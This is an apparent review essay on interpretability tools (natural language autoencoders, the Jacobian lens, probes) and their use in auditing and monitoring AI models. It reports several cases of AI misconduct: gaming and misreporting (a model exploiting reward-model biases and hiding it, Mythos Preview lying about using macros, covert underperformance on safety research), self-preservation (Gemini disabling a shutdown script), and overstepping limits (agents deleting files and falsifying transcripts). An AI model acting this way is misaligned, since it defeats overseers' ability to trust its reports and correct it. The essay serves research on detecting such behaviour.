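More recently, researchers have given AI agents a whole model to investigate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training text included a fake University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

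The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the experiment, it could question the model, search the training data or look up features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To succeed, the agent had to find the model's strange habits and also discover that the model had learned of them as documented biases of reward models.

The SAE did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that tied the habits to reward models. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, where the fake paper was, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched data from later stages of training, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start there. A human investigator could make the same mistake, but a thousand copies of one agent may all make it.

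### Whether AI can judge research

An investigator also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this across AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would give the same proposal the higher score 77% of the time.

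In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55. Random guessing would agree on about 46, and with so few pairs the difference is slightly less than two standard errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general agent tasks. Almost all the models in the study scored within two standard deviations of chance, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

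The benchmark may underrate the models. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project worked.

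Still, the results don't justify letting a model decide alone which explanations are good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations directly. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train two networks, both made from copies of the model they want to explain:

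1. Run the original model on some text and save its activation h at one token, from a middle or late layer.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt, in the place of a word. The first network, the verbalizer, continues the prompt with a description z of up to a few hundred tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the second network, the reconstructor. It outputs its estimate of h.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to make its estimate more accurate, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

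In symbols, training minimises

loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

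The loss doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. When they skipped this step in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. They also checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so it was probably using their ordinary meaning.

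### Testing the translations

The most convincing example involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This made them suspect the training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The NLA suggested where to look, but these examples support the result even if the NLA is unreliable.

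Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They returned to the couplet about grabbing a carrot, this time with Opus 4.6, and found that the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added change was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

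A second experiment is more informative, because steering a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whatever it had planned. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something that the model's choice depended on. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

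With an NLA, the investigating agent could also identify the root cause of the modified Haiku's behaviour without access to the training data, which it could not do reliably with other tools. The NLA's training text did not include the fake Oxford paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the modified model, which had learned from that paper, and some descriptions named the study. The choice of layer mattered a lot. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models.

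Another use is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations at 50 random tokens of each response into text and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down any suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged.

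Nobody can observe what the model actually suspected, so these comparisons are about as good as the evidence can get. They support ranking tests by how much suspicion they arouse, but the absolute numbers mean little. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion in more responses than the NLA flagged. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion failed to mention it.

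### Invented content

NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. Removing a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

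All of these checks test claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A claim that the model is "planning to mislead the grader" can't be checked this way. Such claims could be more or less accurate than the checkable ones, and the measured error rate doesn't show which.

The deeper objection is that the verbalizer is a capable language model and can draw its own conclusions. Suppose the original model has represented "Dallas" and "state capital" but has not yet computed "Austin". The verbalizer could infer the answer itself and write that the model is thinking of Austin. That description would be plausible and would help the reconstructor, but it would be wrong about what the model had computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation. They reply that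 the verbalizer has less to draw conclusions from because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it knows it is being tested. Such a question suggests an answer, which can make the oracle's response less reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question, their oracles' scores changed by up to 10%. One oracle also confidently invented a reason for a response about electronic locks. An unprompted mention of testing in a description of the activation is therefore stronger evidence that the model knows it is being tested than a "yes" from an oracle.

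Translators may leave things out as well. Some models contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, and a model may be unable to state its own trigger even when other methods can detect it. Translators also have to skip parts of long transcripts. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Translating the agent's thirty million tokens at a single layer would require the NLA to write about fifteen billion tokens.

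### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method gives up sentences and returns single words. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic released it in July 2026, and *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) describes it as a way to read thoughts that a model has but doesn't express. It works like this:

1. Run the model on many texts. At each position, calculate how a tiny change in each number at a chosen layer would change each number at the last layer. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
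2. Average these tables over a large number of positions to get one matrix, J, for that layer.
3. To read a new activation h from that layer, multiply it by J.
4. Apply the model's usual last steps, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* sets them out: normalise the result, then convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In symbols,

scores = U · norm(J h),

where U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

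An older method, the logit lens, skips the first three steps and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. This fails if the two layers represent concepts differently. Suppose the first number in an activation represents "Texas" in the middle layer but "blue" in the last layer, where the second number represents "Texas". The logit lens would decode the middle-layer activation (1, 0) as "blue". If J swaps the two numbers, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and decodes it as "Texas".

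The Jacobian lens does not use a second language model, so it cannot make up an explanation. But it returns a list of words, which is easy to over-interpret. If the lens returns "test" while an agent is working on software, the word could refer to a software test or to an evaluation of the agent.

Interventions give some evidence that the words matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers intervened on Claude's representation of Spanish. Claude then answered a question that depended on the language with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. The model therefore seems to use the same fact in two ways, and the intervention affected only the one involved in reporting and flexible reasoning. This means that the lens can miss knowledge that the model uses automatically.

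The J-lens may not work on every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny and old, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but it counts against the general claim that the Jacobian corrects for differences between layers.

Averaging is one likely source of trouble, because it counts every position equally and some positions contribute very noisy slopes. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey present a version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than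 the original lens.

### Whether written reasoning states what drove the answer

The easiest explanation to get is the one the model writes itself. Researchers can test it by introducing something that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

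Those models are now old, and an unmentioned hint could still be harmless. But a model may also write steps that it didn't take. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a user asks for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and says that they got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine without tools, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that fitted.

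Newer models also leave out motives that matter to an overseer. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and wrote in its script that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model never discussed a grader in its written output, but the NLA descriptions referred to misleading one. The evidence for that motive depends on the NLA, while the false statement can be seen in the script itself.

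The reasons a model leaves out of its written reasoning matter most when a monitor has no other clues. A monitor that can see an agent delete a database can detect the deletion without reading the agent's reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main sign that something is wrong.

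Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its written reasoning may not mention the hint. In a forty-step proof, the later steps usually have to build on the earlier ones, so a reader can see at least part of the work. The thought anchors experiments are consistent with this, since changing certain sentences changed the answer.

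### Introspection

A model can also answer questions about itself after the fact, but its answers may be wrong. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out that it ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. Haiku wasn't lying, at least in the ordinary sense, but it had not used that method.

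In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can observe their own activations by adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions. This is better evidence than a plausible self-description, because the experimenter knows the right answer and the prompt doesn't contain it. The result shows a real but unreliable ability, though an inserted concept may be easier to notice than the ordinary causes of a decision.

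Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs to follow-up questions for two reasons. A model that can introspect might still not report honestly. Also, a model asked afterwards whether a conversation was a test can reread the conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The argument for trusting written reasoning depends on models needing it for difficult work, and they now need it less than they did. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

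In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link such gains to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect.

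This will be hard to avoid, because pretraining works by lowering perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and poorer monitorability, and asks all leading developers to publish their perplexity scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so, and draganover reports that both are discussing oversight that goes beyond reading chains of thought. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a token.

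Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at this and described it as reassuring. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. They call both of their measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

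In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition covers more than the chain of thought, so even when a model writes less, people can still learn about it from its actions.

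The decline is not uniform. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra generally wrote less reasoning than earlier models and was harder to monitor, but that its reasoning was generally more informative than GPT-6 Astra's when the two were about the same length. Training might also reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing after other training, and it also helped in models without such damage.

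That is encouraging, and developers could adopt it without training a model to please a particular monitor. But it doesn't reduce what the model can work out without writing it down. As that ability grows, overseers who want to know why a model made a decision will depend more on methods that read its activations. Anthropic, whose early interpretability research mapped mechanisms, already emphasises tools that describe a model's workings in plain language.

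### Who checks the explainer

If one model explains the agent and another checks the explanation, someone still has to verify the second model's judgments. Adding more models doesn't help much if they all miss the same errors. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, Claude models wrote the summaries that started the training, translated the activations, judged whether claims were true, investigated the modified model and graded the investigators' reports. The researchers checked samples of the grading by hand, but a flaw common to all Claude models could have affected every stage.

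The checker might also do worse than it could without revealing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that a leading model does this on safety research, which includes interpretability.

A company could use a weaker explainer, such as an older model that it has studied for longer and that would be less able to deceive anyone. But a weaker model may not understand a stronger one. In most of the successes so far, a stronger model explained a weaker one. GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and Sonnet 4.6 investigated a modified version of the older 3.5 Haiku. The strongest model has no stronger model to explain it. An NLA's verbalizer avoids this difference in ability because it starts as a copy of the model it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might be honest even about a dishonest model, since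 its training rewards it for conveying what is in the activation. However, that training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, and they found many false claims in text that helped it.

Testing an explanation by its predictions on new cases requires less trust in the explainer. If an explanation implies that the agent will leave out refunds in next month's invoices but include discounts, the company can check those invoices. The explanation passes if its predictions are better than those people would make without it, whether or not the explainer was honest. Bills and colleagues' test works this way, and so does an NLA's reconstruction error, which is the distance between two lists of numbers.

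Such tests catch common errors but often miss rare ones. Two of the NLA researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the automatic grader for evaluation awareness, and agreed with it 97% of the time. If an explainer misled people in one case in a thousand, a random sample of 186 cases would have about an 83% chance of containing no misleading ones (0.999¹⁸⁶ ≈ 0.83). An explainer that misled people on purpose could also choose cases that nobody was likely to check.

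Causal tests give stronger evidence because the experimenter creates the case. Suppose the explanation is that the agent left out refunds because it mistook them for duplicate payments. The company can give the refunds distinct reference numbers and run the agent again. If the total now includes the refunds, and still does in repeated tests, the explanation is well supported regardless of its source. The rabbit and mouse experiment is equally strong because anyone can count how the lines end.

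But a causal test checks only the claim someone thought to test. The explainer might be right about the refunds but leave out of its report that it also found the agent had hidden a payment. The company could confirm everything in the report and still not know about the payment.

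## Whether explanation gives control

Suppose the company's investigation missed nothing, so it knows both why the agent left out refunds and that the agent hid a payment. According to the fourth premise, this knowledge lets the company control the agent. But some kinds of control require a much more complete explanation than others.

| Aim | Example | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
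| Predict behaviour | Will the agent leave out refunds next month? | The main causes of that behaviour in the situations the agent will meet |
| Detect bad intent | Is the agent hiding a payment now? | One reliable sign of it |
| Correct the model | How can the company stop it? | A cause that someone can change, and the side effects of changing it |
| Certify safety | Will the agent ever do serious harm? | Every mechanism that could lead to serious harm, in any situation |

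Detection needs the least understanding. A probe can flag deception even if nobody knows how the network came to deceive. A partial explanation can also be enough for prediction. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted when GPT-2 small would choose the wrong name, although they hadn't explained its MLP blocks.

Correction is harder, because a network may have more than one way of doing the same thing. When researchers switched off GPT-2 small's name mover heads, backup heads took over. Likewise, if a developer deletes the mechanism behind the hidden payment, another may do the same job. But developers don't always have to edit the network. After Anthropic's researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to half-translated training examples, the obvious remedy was to fix the examples.

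Certification requires the most from interpretability. Nobody can rule out every hidden mechanism in a general system, so certifiers could realistically claim only that the chance of serious harm is below some limit.

### The case for looking inside

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) compares the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. It argues that developers could use such a scan to find and block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Businesses could also use AI in settings where even a few mistakes would do too much harm.

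Many people go further and argue that only interpretability can make powerful AI safe. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, sets out the reasoning before criticising it:

1. A sophisticated AI that wanted to deceive people could say whatever they hoped to hear and behave perfectly in every test.
2. So its words and behaviour can't show whether its aims are good.
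3. Faking the computation behind its behaviour would be much harder.
4. So people have to inspect that computation.

The third step has some support. Natural language autoencoders detected signs that a model suspected it was being tested, even though it hadn't written anything about this. But "much harder" doesn't mean impossible, and the argument also depends on reliable tools.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. Each message gives only a little information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state, and programmers who start using one often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't.

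Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than other kinds of safety work. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that still applies after the architecture changes. Developers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes would break it. Those who know only that it works are like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the fault disappears, and they may get no warning when the fault returns.

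This is a good reason to want understanding, but understanding one architecture doesn't automatically mean understanding the next. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years trying to solve a problem that InceptionV1's architecture largely caused.

### The case against

Nanda compiled a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) disagrees with most of them, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". Segerie thinks this is particularly true of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and tests so that it can pursue other aims later.

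Google DeepMind's interpretability team later studied a case that fits this objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers started by reading the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

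That worked because the model's confusion was visible in the text it wrote. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Segerie's advice was easier to follow in 2023 than it is now.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside a network, but from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons. For example, researchers can record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction that researchers can use to detect dishonesty, or to steer the model away from it, without tracing circuits. Olah's warning about dog heads applies to such directions, since a detector may respond to something that only tends to accompany dishonesty. But researchers can test whether steering works even if they aren't sure what the direction represents.

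Nanda once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but now doubts that any current approach can do so against superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. Nanda's rough standard is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers rarely have known right answers to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd, half-learned rules alongside their tidier mechanisms. More generally, it is hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

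Tests of behaviour have equally serious problems, so Nanda doesn't recommend relying on them instead. Nanda advises using several imperfect defences, including interpretability. Nanda makes one exception to this pessimism, which is that nobody can say what a data centre full of AI researchers might find if they did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work.

One reader of Nanda's essay, who has experience in neuroscience, doubts that the ability to easily record and change every neuron would solve neuroscience, though many interpretability researchers seem to assume it would. The reader thinks interpretability can learn more from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. This objection matters for Kästner and Crook's argument, which relies heavily on how easy it is to experiment on networks. But AI researchers can also look up how they trained a network, or retrain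 it differently, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people can find a motive that a model hides. One group of researchers produced the model that auditing agents later investigated, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general rather than following a list of learned habits.

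Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. After an open investigation, each team was told about one of the model's strange habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes to find the revealing documents in that data. The researcher gave the model prompts describing an AI with potentially worrying behaviours and looked through the active SAE features until they found one that responded to text about the biases of reward models.

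Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first because they seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But when they used the same prompt in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, it found the revealing documents equally well.

The SAE did better when the researchers started from the behaviour. For example, an auditor might want to know why a model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A semantic search for the recipe returned other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about the biases of reward models. The researchers turned these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

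Other successful methods didn't use the model's internals. The model had learned to hide its motive when writing as the assistant, but when researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, the messages it wrote for the user sometimes included questions about that motive.

The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show which methods are best. It was also easier than a real audit in one important respect, because a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't yet show whether interpretability helps in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since strengthened the case that it does, because their agents found the cause without the training data.

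### A model that recognises tests

Interpretability was more clearly useful in the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested models on 100 scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of its responses it said it might be in a test, and that suspicion could have been the only reason it behaved well.

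Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document that accompanied the model's release, describes how researchers investigated this:

1. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario".
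2. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.
3. They ran the 100 scenarios again and counted the misaligned actions and the mentions of testing.
4. For comparison, they did the same with ten random SAE features at the same strength.

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned testing. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at 0% or raised it to 1–5%, and the most effective raised it to 8% or 9%. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and never produced a misaligned action, so the effect didn't come from simply disturbing the model.

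The figure often quoted for this result, a rise in misalignment from 0% to about 8%, is the largest effect among 14 attempts, at steering strengths that the researchers had adjusted to make effects visible. It isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

The steering may also have done more than remove the model's suspicion. Some of the directions might represent ethical behaviour as well as awareness of tests, though the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. The steering may have stopped the model from considering ethics, or it may have made the model reason less well.

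Two other sets of scenarios gave more reassuring results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misaligned actions from zero to at most a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misaligned actions stayed at zero. Steering had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training, so later training seems to have improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests.

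In this example, partial understanding gave the researchers some control, although only over the test. Nobody had traced how Sonnet 4.5 recognises an evaluation or how that affects its choices, but the researchers needed only a direction, a way to change it and a good comparison.

Such checks have since become part of Anthropic's audits. It repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and used interpretability to investigate a few cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. The audit of Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders. In 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that awareness of tests had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

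### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators know that something went wrong and want to know why. If a model adds a security flaw to important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They may need to write a clearer prompt if it was confused, or withdraw the model if it was scheming.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports growing demand for this work at Anthropic. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of these incidents often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into them.

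The outside investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had to do without such methods. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' own written reasoning. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts and had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined that model's activations.

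Reading the activations might have helped, because the agents could edit a transcript more easily than the computation behind it. But the incident also supports Segerie's point. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, a simpler tool could have prevented the harm, whereas even the best explanation of the break-in afterward could only help prevent future ones.

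### Finding one bad motive and ruling out all of them

Motives raise the same difficulty as the bank's postcodes. An investigator can show that the agent hid the payment on purpose by finding one mechanism and confirming it with a test, but no single finding can show that the agent has no bad motives.

Google DeepMind's team therefore looks for enough evidence to decide between explanations of a single incident. It no longer tries to prove that a model is aligned, meaning that the model has the goals its developers intend.

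In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, one direction that produced misaligned actions, while random ones didn't, was enough to raise a concern about the test. If none of the 14 directions had produced misaligned actions, a fifteenth still might have. Tests of behaviour can also miss rare failures.

Nanda asked whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. A reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another reader replied that even explanations of tiny parts of models account for only 20% to 50% of what those parts do. Nanda added that many pieces that make sense separately might still combine into something unexpected.

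Another reader argued that nobody needs such a proof. In this view, each generation of AI will either help its developers make the next one more trustworthy or secretly preserve its own aims, so it would be enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That question is much easier, but the answer is reliable only if the tools catch about the same share of deception in each generation. If newer models were harder to catch deceiving, measured deception could fall while actual deception rose.

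### Alarms for rare behaviour

Detection seems the easiest kind of control, but it becomes difficult when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is seriously wrong. A detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, it would produce these results:

| Type of action | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 100 | 99 |
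| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. In general,

P(wrong | alarm) = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)],

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Developers can also check each alarm with a second detector. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. A third detector leaves about 97 correct alarms and one false one. But each extra check lets a few more bad actions through, and if all three detectors mistake ordinary software tests for evaluations, the extra checks hardly help.

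Interpretability could be particularly useful here, because a probe on a model's activations may make different mistakes from a monitor that reads its text. Probes also add little computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for watching the company's own agents that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end.

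Investigating an incident is easier than monitoring, because investigators start with good reason for suspicion. If there is a 10% chance, before the detector is run, that an agent acted deceptively, an alarm from the same detector would be right 92% of the time.

This assumes someone knows how often the detector is right. Developers can measure its accuracy on deception they have planted or provoked, but it may be less accurate on deception that arises in ordinary training. A signal can also become uninformative if developers use it as a training target, because training then rewards the model for avoiding the signal, whether or not the behaviour changes.

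### Two laboratories change their aims

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network fully or nearly so. Pragmatic interpretability uses partial understanding to solve particular safety problems, and judges its methods by measurable results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from the first to the second. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written with seven colleagues, gives three main reasons:

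- Models had become much more capable, so researchers could study safety questions that had previously been hypothetical.
- The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own.
- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that mattered most, which involves large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of thought.

Each project now starts with an important goal, such as finding out whether a model is scheming. The researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. For example, they might try to uncover a motive that someone has planted in a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

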